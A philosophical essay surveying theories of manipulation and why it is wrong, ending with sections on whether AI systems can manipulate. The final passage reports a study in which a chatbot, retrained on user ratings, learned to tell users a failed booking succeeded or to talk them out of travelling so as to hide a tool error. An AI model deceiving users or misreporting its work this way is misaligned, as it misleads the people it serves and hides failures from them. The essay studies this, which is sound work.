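Klenk describes two politicians. The first has learned from the work of the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that voters are irrational. He makes sexist comments to enrage the opposition, and their angry response dismays his supporters and some undecided voters and helps his campaign. The second has found that voters care a great deal about the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins the election, though she does not care about it at all.

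Anger at sexist comments is appropriate, so the opponents do not seem to fall short of the ideal for emotions. But on the influencer-relative standard, whether the politician manipulates them depends on what he thinks of his own comments. If he knows they are offensive, he is trying to make his opponents as angry as he thinks they should be. If he sincerely believes there is nothing wrong with them, he is trying to provoke anger he considers groundless, so he counts as a manipulator. It would be strange if that sincere belief made him more manipulative.

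The ideal of attention gives a more sensible explanation. The politician may be counting on his opponents being too angry to notice that their protests help him. He may also want undecided voters to think about the noise of the protests instead of what he said, which would make the protests a red herring. But some opponents will see what he is doing and protest anyway, because they think nobody should let such comments pass. These opponents have no faulty state of mind. He has left them with only bad options, which is closer to what the malingerer did to the psychiatrist. Noggle would probably call this maneuvering.

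The insincere environmentalist is the harder case. Klenk does not say what the candidate does after the election. If she never meant to carry out her policies, she has deceived the voters about what they would get. But she might carry them out to win re-election. In that case, the voters' beliefs about the environment are true, their concern for it is proportionate, and they get the policies they voted for. They could be wrong only about why she argues for those policies.

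### Good reasoning and bypass accounts

Gorin directs his cases mainly at the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. The man in Trust Me does not bypass his friend's reasoning, since his plan depends on her ability to recognize good advice. Gorin considers three possible meanings of "subverting" her reasoning: causing a state, such as fear, that stops it from working properly, preventing it from serving her own ends, or preventing it from leading her to what she really has reason to do. The man does none of these. His friend weighs what he tells her and reaches the right conclusions.

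The ideal-deviation account works better here because people can reason faultlessly and still end up with a false belief, as the swindler's victim did. The friend has excellent evidence that the man is honest. For Noggle, it matters that the man thinks this conclusion is false, whether or not her reasoning is flawed.

A bypass theorist who defines manipulation as hidden influence can say more about Trust Me than one who looks for damaged reasoning, but only if an influence counts as hidden when its purpose is hidden. The friend can see that the man is advising her and arguing with her, but she doesn't know his purpose.

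### A false belief about the manipulator's intentions

Belohrad builds on this point in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that Noggle's theory can survive Gorin's challenge because manipulation essentially involves deceiving people about the manipulator's intentions. On this view, the friend in Trust Me wrongly thinks that the man just wants to help her, and the environmentalist's voters wrongly think that she cares. These beliefs are faulty states because they are false.

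Gorin provides some of the best evidence for this. He says in his draft that the man in Trust Me masks his intentions. He also describes an employee, Carlos, who tells his boss Lucinda that her restructuring of the company's distribution system was brilliant. Carlos believes this, and Lucinda has already heard it from many other people. But Carlos has just had a bad performance review, and he would have said the same even if he had thought her incompetent. He deceives Lucinda only about why he is praising her.

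We can test the idea by making the intention public. Suppose the insincere environmentalist tells the voters that she doesn't care about forests, but that they do, and that she is giving them the best reasons to protect forests. If they check her arguments and elect her, it would be odd to say she had manipulated them. Her arguments and motives are the same as before, and the only difference is that the voters are no longer wrong about her. Dowding and Oprea's "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is seems to rest on a similar thought.

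Klenk considers a defence of this kind and thinks it is close to viciously circular. He asks which norm the environmentalist's voters have violated, and suggests a norm against acting on disingenuous influences. Manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone violate a norm about not being manipulated, which doesn't explain what manipulation is. He argues that the alternative is to say the politician has violated a norm of honesty. But that would be a different theory, because Noggle's ideals apply to the target.

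Belohrad can appeal to the ideal that beliefs should be true, without adding a norm against acting on disingenuous influences. The voters falsely believe that the politician cares about the environment, and the ideal they fall short of does not mention manipulation. Klenk also finds it implausible that the voters should have to meet norms that apply only given full information. But the swindler's victim had no way of knowing that he was not a policeman either, and nobody denies that her belief was faulty.

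Even if the voters have good reasons for supporting her policies, their mistake matters in an election because they can't foresee every decision a politician will have to make, so they need to know what she cares about. It would matter much less if she had written an anonymous pamphlet. Gorin suggests a "Transparency Norm", on which people should not hide their intentions from someone when those intentions are relevant to that person's own intentions or interests. He thinks its demands vary with the context, which would help explain why a barrister who privately doubts her client's story doesn't manipulate the jury by arguing for it well. The jurors know that arguing for him is her job.

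Influencers who are open about their aims pose a more serious problem for Belohrad. In Gorin's case Off the Wagon, Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion, and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and he does not hide his aim. After a stressful event, Wilson has a drink, then more, and loses the promotion. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, also denies that all manipulation involves deception.

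Belohrad discusses a similar example from Rudinow, in which a wife openly says that she wants to keep her husband at home by seducing him. Belohrad replies that she can be open only because Rudinow has stipulated that she is certain her husband will not be able to resist. In the notes to *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, he also seems willing to grant that this kind of influence may be neither coercion nor manipulation. His reply about certainty does not work for Adams, who is not certain of success and has to keep trying.

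Noggle can handle this case more easily. Adams is making a desire stronger than the target thinks it should be, as Satan did to Christ. That is manipulation on the 1996 account whether or not Wilson knows about it. So Noggle can agree with Belohrad that people who argue insincerely create false beliefs about their own motives, without agreeing that every manipulator does.

### Is it manipulation at all?

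Noggle could also deny that insincere but sound argument is manipulation. A chemistry teacher who has lost all interest in chemistry and teaches only for the salary may still give her pupils good reasons to believe that matter consists of atoms. Klenk himself accepts that a marketer can put up a poster describing the real benefits of a new drug without manipulating anyone, even if the marketer doesn't care about the ends of everyone who sees it. If so, it isn't obvious why the environmentalist should count as a manipulator when she only gives voters sound arguments, though we can still call her a hypocrite.

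This reply is convincing about the environmentalist if she only argues and doesn't act as if she cares. It is much less convincing about Carlos, because most people would call a calculating flatterer manipulative even when his praise is deserved. It would be least convincing about Trust Me, where the man gives good advice to prepare for a lie. But Noggle doesn't need it there, because the man is trying to create trust that he thinks would be misplaced.

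### Influence that does not track reasons

Gorin concludes that we should look at how the influence relates to reasons, not at whether the target ends up in a faulty state. In a 2018 chapter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons".

His draft explains this by a contrast with someone who sincerely wants to persuade. If she notices halfway through that her argument is unsound, she will normally stop, even if her listener hasn't noticed, because she wants him to be convinced for the right reasons. The man in Trust Me, however, would stop giving good advice if he found out that his friend was so gullible that she would believe the lie anyway, or so sceptical that she never would. Gorin says that when people in the friend's position do what they have reason to do, it is a matter of "normative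 luck".

On this view, influence can fail to track reasons in several ways. A manipulator may want someone to do something he thinks she has no good reason to do. He may want her to do something she has reason to do, but not want it for that reason, as in Trust Me. Or he may want her to do it because she has reason to, but use a method unrelated to that reason. Gorin calls this last kind paternalistic.

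In the variation on the Skinner story, the students secretly condition him to stand where he already thought he should. This is not manipulation by Noggle's test, but it is on Gorin's account, because the students chose conditioning only for its effect, and it has no connection with Skinner's reason for moving. Many people would agree with Gorin.

They would probably side with Noggle about the drug poster. The marketer describes the drug's benefits because this sells the drug, and if he cares about nothing else, he seems to be a manipulator on Gorin's account. Klenk uses the poster to argue against a closely related test, on which people manipulate if they do not care whether the change they want is reasonable for the target. He objects that only altruistic or mutually beneficial influence would pass this test. He thinks instead that manipulators do not care whether their means of influence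 reveals reasons to the target. Gorin could perhaps reply that the marketer also values telling the truth for its own sake, but many marketers do not.

Massimo Renzo published a stricter version of the idea in 2025. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, in order to make them fall short. They may fall short by not doing what they have reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. Manipulators achieve this by exploiting the target's practical agency, her capacity to decide and act for reasons, and not by going around it. (Renzo also uses this to explain why manipulation is wrong.)

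In Barnhill's nurse case, a patient has good reason to take his heart medicine but takes it for the wrong reason, to please a nurse who is flirting with him. Renzo's definition also gives a reason to exclude Barnhill's Ecstasy case, since a drug that makes Janice agreeable does not exploit her ability to act for reasons. The definition's implications for Skinner are less clear, because conditioning may not involve his practical agency either.

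By Renzo's definition, the insincere environmentalist does not seem to manipulate her voters if they vote for her because her policies are good, since they do the right thing for the right reason. On this point his view differs from Gorin's and agrees with the reply that insincere argument need not be manipulation.

The politician who makes sexist comments is a more interesting test, because his opponents' anger may be as strong as it should be and they may know all the relevant facts. But if they have most reason to stay quiet, he has used their ability to recognize an insult to get them to speak out. Under Renzo's definition, this can be manipulation even if nothing is wrong with their anger.

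But whether they have most reason to stay quiet depends on which kind of reason counts. If they want to win the election, perhaps they do. If they have a moral duty to speak up for the people he insulted, they respond well to their reasons by protesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem for reasons-tracking accounts. Reasons may be objective or subjective, moral or prudential, strategic and so on, and we can't evaluate these accounts until we know which kinds of reasons manipulators stop people from responding to.

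The choice between objective and subjective reasons matters in another of Gorin's cases. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, wants Jacques to kill himself and so presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques then kills himself. If Jacques's reasons depend on what he believes and values, he responded to them without any mistake. If they are objective, and he had good reason to live whether or not God exists, James led him to act against them. Noggle's account handles the case without a theory of practical reasons, as long as James thinks that Jacques has something to live for even if God doesn't exist. James is then trying to make Jacques believe something false about his own life, whether or not the arguments about God are sound.

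Reasons-tracking accounts also face the dispute over whose view counts. Gorin's draft classifies manipulation by what the influencer believes about the target's reasons. This raises the problem of Werner's Egon again. He thinks other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests, and he might just as easily think they have every reason to serve him. If objective reasons count instead, people could again manipulate each other in good faith. The two families of accounts may not differ much, however, since Noggle suggests in his 2025 book that the Mistake Account can be put in terms of tracking reasons.

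### Doing without a definition

Some philosophers conclude that no definition will fit all these cases. In a 1995 paper, Felicia Ackerman argued that the term "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". She connects it with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethicalness, inhibiting rational deliberation and playing on non-rational impulses. No single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative.

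Cohen (2025) develops this kind of view at book length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that cases belong to it by resembling clear examples to varying degrees. To see an influence as manipulation is to see it through a metaphor he calls "mechanification", in which one person operates another like a mechanism. How well the metaphor fits depends on whether the influencer intends to influence the target in this way, gets into her head, exploits her psychological vulnerabilities and conceals what he is doing. It also depends on whether the effects are unwelcome to her and how far the influence departs from what people would expect in the situation. Most of these factors are matters of degree, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence.

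This explains the disagreements fairly well. Adams hides nothing from Wilson, but he exploits a serious vulnerability and does her great harm. The insincere environmentalist hides her motive, but she exploits no weakness and gives voters what they want, so we would expect people to be unsure whether she is manipulative. When she announces that she doesn't care about forests, she no longer hides her motive, and very few features of the cluster remain.

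Cohen's view has the disadvantage of ruling out very few verdicts. Someone who thinks the environmentalist is a clear manipulator can give more weight to concealment, and someone who disagrees can give more weight to vulnerability. The metaphor does not settle the matter, because people disagree about whether she is operating the voters like a machine or reasoning with them. Noggle's 1996 metaphor of psychological levers is much the same, but he added that manipulators move the levers away from the settings that they themselves consider ideal. That claim can be tested against counterexamples, and several of those in this section turned out to be weaker than they looked.

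*Defining Manipulation* (2025) denies that manipulation has a single definition. It instead proposes understanding manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice, which is meant to capture many cases. Sunstein also doubts that manipulation is one coherent concept with necessary and sufficient conditions, but Whitfield argues against him in *On the concept of political manipulation*. Whitfield thinks political theory needs such a concept because liberals have concentrated on coercion, sometimes ignoring other ways of undermining people's agency.

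## Why would leading someone astray be wrong?

In 1996, Noggle thought that a correct definition of manipulation should make it easy to see why manipulation is wrong, because people already connect manipulating someone with treating her as a machine. He took the simplicity of his own explanation as evidence that his definition was right.

The explanation is hardest to defend when the manipulator means well. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Suppose they are friends and he does it by playing on her fear. He thinks the danger of going back warrants a fear of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but Tonya misses her partner and her fear is only at 3. If Irving reminds her of the last beating to raise her fear to 6, this is non-rational counselling,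 so there is no manipulation to object to.

But suppose Irving doubts that a 6 will be enough. Every evening he tells her true stories about women whose partners killed them, although he thinks her own partner is very unlikely to do that. He keeps going until she is at 9 and can hardly sleep. By Noggle's definition, he is now manipulating her. The stories work, and on balance she is much better off, so if he has done something wrong, the harm to her is not the main reason.

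*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) offers another reason based on welfare: manipulators replace the choices of people who know their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. This explains why well-meant manipulation often turns out badly, but it explains less in this case, because Irving is holding Tonya to a choice she made herself.

### Promises and friendships

Noggle first considers whether manipulation breaks a promise. The legal philosopher Charles Fried argued that anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that he believes it. On a similar view, everyone would be under an implicit contract not to manipulate each other.

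Noggle doesn't think a social contract can explain why manipulating feelings is wrong in the way it might explain why lying is. Language depends on the expectation that people will mostly say what they believe, but social life doesn't depend in the same way on people leaving each other's feelings alone. A contract also has to be enforceable, so the parties need a way to tell when someone has broken it. We can often catch a liar by comparing what he said with what he evidently believes. To catch Irving, we would have to know what he privately thinks of Tonya's fear.

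The point about enforcement depends on Noggle's influencer-relative standard. Under an objective standard, we would not need to know how frightened Irving thinks Tonya should be, only whether he was making her more frightened than the danger warranted. That would still be hard to judge, but courts and families regularly make such judgements.

Noggle holds that friends are different, because genuine friendship requires giving up manipulation, as does any relationship based on trust, respect and a desire for the other person's good. He thinks this is probably as necessary to such relationships as giving up lying is to language. Irving has therefore broken an implicit agreement with Tonya. If she finds out, she may wonder which of his other remarks he made for their effect.

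Betraying a friendship can't be the whole explanation, because a stranger on a train who frightened Tonya in the same way would still seem to have done something questionable.

### Manipulating a stranger

Noggle argues that manipulation between strangers is wrong because manipulators try to thwart goals that people have simply as rational and moral agents. He argues that his ideals for belief and desire are goals of any rational agent. He connects the ideals for emotion with moral agency, because emotions attach us to the people and projects we care about. Without emotions, we would be "cold calculators". Someone who tries to push a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from these ideals fails to respect her agency and so treats her as less than a person.

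This describes Irving's behaviour fairly well. Tonya is trying to think about her future, and some fear would help by keeping her aware of the danger. At a level of 9, the fear makes it hard for her to think about anything else, such as where to live or what to tell her mother. Irving knows this and keeps telling the stories.

The argument has a gap, however. Noggle defines manipulation by what the influencer considers ideal, but he says that leading people away from the ideals is wrong because the ideals "are in fact ideal". The influencer can be mistaken about what is ideal. Suppose Irving has underestimated the partner, who really would kill Tonya, so that a 9 is the right level of fear. Irving still thinks he is exaggerating, so by Noggle's definition he is manipulating her, but he has led her to the level of fear that is in fact ideal.

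Noggle can answer that the disrespect is in the attempt to lead someone astray, as it is with a lie that happens to be true. On this view, the sincere racist doesn't commit this particular wrong, because he leads people astray without meaning to.

### Is a mistake the right kind of badness?

According to the encyclopedia, Noggle argues in his 2025 book that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, which are bad. This explanation focuses on what happens to the target, whereas the 1996 explanation focused on what the manipulator was trying to do. It also assumes less, since people who have never thought about respect for rational agency still want to avoid mistakes.

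In his encyclopedia survey, Noggle mentions the worry that a mistake may not explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation. He cites Cohen for a more general doubt about whether mistakes are bad in the right way to explain what is bad about wrongful manipulation.

Tonya could have reached 9 without Irving, by listening to true-crime podcasts late at night. Her fear would have been just as excessive and she would have slept just as badly, but nobody would have violated her. If she discovers that Irving chose his stories to frighten her, she has something to resent. The mistake is the same in both cases, so its badness can't by itself explain why she is violated only when Irving causes it.

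Noggle could compare mistakes to injuries. A broken leg is equally bad whether you fell or someone pushed you, though you resent only the push. The badness of the injury still helps explain why pushing people is wrong. Similarly, leading you astray could be wrong because it deliberately inflicts something bad on you, namely a mistake.

But we usually resent a push more when it does more damage, and our resentment of manipulation doesn't seem to follow that pattern. Tonya's mistake may have saved her life, and she could still be furious with Irving. The passer-by whom Smith sends away with "No clue!" may lose ten minutes because of his false belief, and it would be odd for him to feel violated. The 1996 explanation accounts better for Tonya's anger, because Irving's disrespect does not depend on how much her mistake harmed her. But it is no better at explaining the passer-by's reaction, because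 it also treats Smith's lie as an affront to the passer-by's agency.

### Always wrong, outweighed, or only presumed wrong

Irving may have done the right thing even if he wronged Tonya in one respect. The view that manipulation is always wrong implies that he shouldn't frighten her even if she would otherwise go back and be killed. The encyclopedia compares this view to Kant's claim that lying is always wrong. It also gives the example of an interrogator who can manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, and hardly anyone thinks he should refuse to do so.

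On a milder view, manipulation is always "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On a third view, manipulation is only presumptively wrong. Circumstances can cancel the presumption, and then the manipulation doesn't count against the act at all.

We can often tell the last two views apart by asking whether another way would have been better. If Irving could have kept Tonya safe just as reliably by appealing to her own reasons for leaving, most people would say he should have. So the manipulation counted against what he did, even if her safety outweighed it.

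Noggle took the second view in 1996. In a footnote, he says that degrading someone always counts against an act, though not always decisively. He says that if the manipulation is a step towards an ideal state, the verdict depends partly on how important that state is and how far the intermediate state falls short of it. Irving could say that Tonya's safety matters enormously and that her terror will fade in a few weeks. Noggle adds that a full answer would need a general theory of how to weigh consequences against other moral considerations, which he does not claim to have.

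The word "always" is probably too strong. A poker player who bluffs tries to give her opponents a false belief, so by Noggle's definition she is manipulating them, but it would be silly to say she should have looked for another way to win. The encyclopedia says manipulation may not be wrong at all in some cases, such as trickery in games and playing on the emotions in drama. It tentatively suggests combining the two milder views, as Baron has done. On the combined view, manipulation is presumptively wrong, and where nothing cancels the presumption, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong.

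An ideal-deviation theorist can accept this without changing the definition. The poker players have agreed to a game in which people mislead each other, so a bluff shows them no disrespect. Suppose Tonya had told Irving months ago to scare her by any means he liked if she ever wavered. He would still be manipulating her under the definition, but she could hardly call it an affront. The moral verdict therefore follows less directly from the definition than Noggle suggested, because it also depends on what people have accepted.

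Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation, and that manipulation is indispensable as a "social lubricant". For example, he counts soothing someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that people can get along as manipulation. By Noggle's definition, a host who jokes with an unreasonably nervous guest is usually a counsellor rather than a manipulator, since he is bringing her closer to how she should feel. So Cohen and Noggle disagree partly about which acts are manipulation, not just about how bad manipulation is.

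### Buss on autonomy

Many people would say that Irving wronged Tonya by undermining her autonomy. In a 2005 paper that the encyclopedia discusses, Sarah Buss argues that autonomy has relatively little to do with our duties not to manipulate or deceive each other. Manipulators typically rely on their targets to make their own choices. Irving did not lock the door, and Tonya considered going back and decided against it. If she still made the choice, Buss says, he did not undermine her autonomy.

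One reply is that autonomy includes being able to achieve our chosen ends, which false beliefs can prevent even if our values and reasoning are intact. That fits the swindler's victim, who wanted to help the police, but not Tonya, whose exaggerated fear helped her do what she had decided to do. A defender of autonomy could say instead that Irving reduced Tonya's autonomy for a few weeks to protect it in the long run. This would explain why his act was justified and why another way would still have been better.

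Noggle's 1996 explanation doesn't need either reply. Noggle objects that Irving tried to spoil Tonya's thinking, not that he took away her choice. He can therefore grant that she remained autonomous, just as a person whose intelligence is insulted is no less intelligent.

Buss's other argument is a more serious problem for his view. She denies that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulative influence, because much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which she thinks people often cultivate by manipulation and perhaps could not cultivate without it. If a rational person would welcome such influence, it is hard to see how it could affront that person as a rational agent.

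The definition excludes some of these cases. A man who lights candles to bring out an attraction he thinks is well founded is not trying to lead anyone astray. If he pretends for months to love opera, he is trying to lead his girlfriend astray, and she may reasonably mind. The remaining cases are small pretences that most people forgive or even enjoy, such as waiting a day to answer a message to avoid seeming too eager. It seems best to treat these like bluffs in poker, as manipulation that the other person has more or less accepted.

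### Is the wrong always some other wrong?

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that, setting aside its other bad effects, manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes one of the target's other rights against interference. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, reports several of the cases she uses to support this. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a tie. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, and he starts making risky, bad plays. A negotiator exploits a hostage-taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. All three make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks they do nothing wrong, and that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology.

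On this view, whether Irving wronged Tonya depends on whether he infringed one of her other rights. He didn't lie to her, but she may have a right to settle her own relationships without interference, or their friendship may have given her a right to his candour. The second suggestion is close to Noggle's view of friendship, which traces the wrong to a broken agreement. Gibert and Noggle therefore disagree most about cases involving strangers.

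Parmer replies that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is wrong by default. He also argues that some competitive tactics like the basketball player's are morally controversial, and that where they are permissible, the conventions of competition can explain why.

Parmer also discusses how Gibert handles a harder example. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested in him. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and he doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people but permit manipulating them. He adds that people constantly complain of being manipulated, and that Gibert must explain why they are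 mistaken about what they are complaining about.

The reply about Tom is especially useful to trickery theorists because they see misleading someone as a central form of manipulation. On their view, a right not to be misled is already a large part of a right not to be manipulated. Gibert would have to explain why the right covers false beliefs but not groundless fear or guilt. The saleswoman example still gives her some support, since few customers would demand an apology from a shop for showing them the suits first, although few people would demand one for a small lie either.

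### Using someone's agency against her

Renzo's explanation fits the feeling of violation better. In passages the encyclopedia quotes, he says that the manipulator takes over the target's practical agency and turns it "against itself". Kant held that we must not use people merely as means, and Renzo thinks manipulation breaks this rule in a special way, because the manipulator uses the person's capacity to act for reasons. If Irving had carried Tonya off and locked her in his flat, he would not have needed her judgement. Instead, he relies on her to weigh the danger and decide to stay away. The podcasts could have frightened her just as much, but nobody would have been using her judgement for a purpose of his own.

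Irving wants Tonya to be safe, which is also what she decided on, so it may seem strange to say that he is using her. Renzo replies that paternalists also impose an end, namely that the other person achieve her goal, and do not treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This reply is convincing if Tonya is reconsidering her decision and might have good reasons to change it, but much less so if she had asked Irving to frighten her.

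A trickery theorist can accept much of this. Relying on someone's agency for our own purposes isn't wrong in itself, since a tourist does it whenever he asks for directions. So Renzo has to say what turns a person's agency against itself, and a faulty mental state is a good candidate. Tonya's exaggerated fear affects her deliberation, and her own reasoning leads her to the decision Irving wants.

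Some cases on Noggle's list don't fit Renzo's explanation. Skinner's students did not need Skinner to deliberate about where to stand. Satan's temptation would have worked only if Christ had acted against his own judgement, which looks like a failure of practical agency rather than a use of it. And because Satan failed, he did not use Christ's agency, though Noggle's 1996 account still condemns the attempt. A trickery theorist could keep the older explanation for these cases and use Renzo's for the rest. But having two explanations of why manipulation is wrong would be awkward for Noggle, who devised the Mistake Account to avoid having two kinds of manipulation.

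## Can an AI system manipulate without intending to?

Under Noggle's 1996 definition, a manipulator tries to move the target away from what the manipulator considers ideal for her. A recommender system that picks someone's next video has no obvious opinion about how she ought to feel. A chatbot can write about how she ought to feel, but people disagree about whether the text expresses any opinion of the chatbot's. If it doesn't, the chatbot cannot manipulate her under this influencer-relative standard, whatever it does to her beliefs and emotions.

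Philosophers had already met a version of this problem in people who seem manipulative but have no plan to lead anyone astray.

### Recklessness and Joan's gifts

Baron thinks that a manipulator must want something from the other person but need not intend to lead that person astray. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes an intention to get one's way combined with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". She adds that the manipulator may be unaware of this intention.

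Suppose a man wants to borrow money from his sister. He talks about his debts, then about their late mother, then about how well his sister has done, until something works. He never considers how guilty she should feel, so he isn't trying to make her feel guiltier than she should. He is not a manipulator on Noggle's definition, but Baron's description fits him well.

Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives she thinks show her too little attention. In Manne's story, the gifts are a manipulative attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne even suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan is manipulative.

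Noggle could allow for unconscious intentions, but Joan would still be a hard case for him. She believes her relatives neglect her, so she presumably believes they ought to feel somewhat guilty. If her gifts make them only as guilty as she thinks they should be, she is moving them towards her own idea of their ideal state, and the influencer-relative standard would count her as a counsellor. Baron can say more simply that Joan wants attention and takes no care over how she gets it.

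The encyclopedia adds that young children sometimes behave manipulatively before they can form the complicated intentions that some theories require. A theory that implied a four-year-old could never manipulate his grandmother would be hard to believe. But the child wants something from her, as Joan and the brother do from their families, and it is less clear that a machine wants anything.

### What to say about machines

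The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a digital platform and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as buying a product. Suppose it keeps a banner that says only one hotel room is left, whether or not that is true, because the banner increases bookings. If a hotel manager had written the banner to frighten people into booking, we would call it manipulation.

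On one view, manipulation requires no intention or other state of mind, so the algorithm manipulates people just as the manager would. But this view makes manipulation far too common. A misprinted timetable would manipulate passengers by giving them false beliefs, and a true-crime podcast would manipulate a nervous listener.

The opposite option is to hold that manipulation requires intention and deny that the algorithm manipulates anyone. But a customer who rushes to book has the same false belief and groundless worry as she would if the manager had written the banner. If she complained of manipulation, it would be odd to tell her she was wrong because a computer chose the words.

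Pepp and colleagues take the middle position that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, but technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Nyholm speaks instead of "manipulation-like" influence, which is probably how most people would describe the banner if pressed. But neither label specifies which similarities to manipulation matter. A trickery theorist can say that the banner resembles manipulation because it leaves customers in a faulty state of mind, while a bypass theorist would have to look for a way it bypasses their reasoning.

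We might also trace the manipulation back to the people who built the algorithm. They didn't intend the false banner, but on this view the algorithm is manipulative if they took too little care to prevent banners like it. This applies Baron's point about recklessness to designers, and it puts the responsibility on people who can change the system. But if two companies' algorithms arrived at identical banners and only one company had taken reasonable precautions, the view implies that only the other company's customers were manipulated. It seems more natural to say that the same thing happened to both groups of customers and that one company was more to blame.

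### Klenk's indifference account

Another option is to define manipulation by what the influencer fails to care about, rather than by what he intends. Klenk argues that manipulation is "negligent" or "careless" influence, in which the influencer is indifferent to whether his means of influence reveals reasons to the target.

A method reveals a person's reasons if it gets her to recognize them and thereby makes her more likely to do what they support. Klenk allows that methods other than argument, such as a picture or a display of emotion, can do this, so a photograph of diseased lungs may reveal a smoker's reasons to quit.

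Klenk distinguishes persuaders, coercers and manipulators. A persuader wants someone to change only if the change comes from understanding her reasons. A coercer also depends on reasons, because a threat works by giving the victim a good reason to comply. A manipulator may offer reasons when they are the most effective means available, but revealing them is never his ultimate aim. Klenk compares him to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a bullshitter, someone who does not care whether what he says is true.

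The account has two conditions, and an influencer who violates either is acting manipulatively:

- If his method had not revealed to the target her reasons for doing what he wants, he would have chosen a different method.
- The method he chooses would reveal reasons to her.

The brother who wants a loan violates the first condition because he would have kept talking about their mother whether or not it helped his sister see a reason to lend him money. Joan violates it too, whatever she unconsciously intends.

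Read literally, the second condition counts some people as manipulators even though they are not indifferent at all. A teacher might care very much that her pupils understand why they should revise, but give an explanation so muddled that it reveals nothing to them. Klenk added the condition because of an imaginary case in which the only way to influence Mr Spock is to send him written proofs. Because proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, a schemer could never violate the first condition, but he wouldn't violate the second either. It would be simpler to keep only the first condition and accept that schemers cannot manipulate Spock.

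The first condition suits machines because we can test it without knowing anything about minds. Klenk suggests using causal models to find out whether an influencer's choice of method depends on whether the method reveals reasons. We could apply the same test to the hotel algorithm. It would have kept the banner even if the banner had been false, because it only measures bookings.

However, the test may be too easy to fail. An alarm clock gets people out of bed with an unpleasant noise and cannot care whether the noise reveals reasons to them. Being indifferent usually means not caring when one could or should care, which is why we can blame the brother but not the clock. According to the encyclopedia, the test for technology is whether the way a system operates embodies or displays a concern for how it influences people. That helps a little, since engineers could build such a concern into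 a chatbot by rewarding it only for accurate claims. But a chatbot rewarded only for pleasing users would fail the test even when it pleased them with sound advice.

### Incentives and planning

Computer scientists have tried to define intent so that it applies to software. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe possible definitions of manipulation using four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are interested in systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to.

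A system has an incentive to behave in some way if that behaviour increases its reward during training. For example, a recommender system may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep watching. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If a path runs from the system's actions through a user's preferences to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change those preferences.

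An incentive to manipulate is not enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require intent, which a system has if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. This requirement is meant to distinguish systematically misleading people from doing so by chance. They stress that it makes no claim about the system's mind or moral status and doesn't excuse the system's designers.

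Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Harm is the hardest feature to define, because people's preferences change anyway and many changes do them good. One proposal compares a person with how she would have been if the system had not acted. Another, by Kenton and colleagues, counts "faulty mental states" among the relevant harms, which makes the trickery theorist's idea part of the definition. Carroll and colleagues report that Kenton's group acknowledged that its definition might cover a harmless story that plays on the emotions.

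The definition of intent allows a system to aim at a particular state, such as a customer's belief that rooms are running out. But an ideal-deviation theorist also needs a view about which state would be ideal for the customer, and the definition does not supply one. The obvious source is the objective standard, by which her belief is faulty because there are plenty of rooms.

### A booking assistant that hides its errors

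Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced something close to manipulation without a manipulative designer. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that its developer had trained to be safe, and repeatedly retrained it to get more thumbs-up and fewer thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

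In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. During training, it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage them from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Sometimes it kept asking for more details as if nothing had happened.

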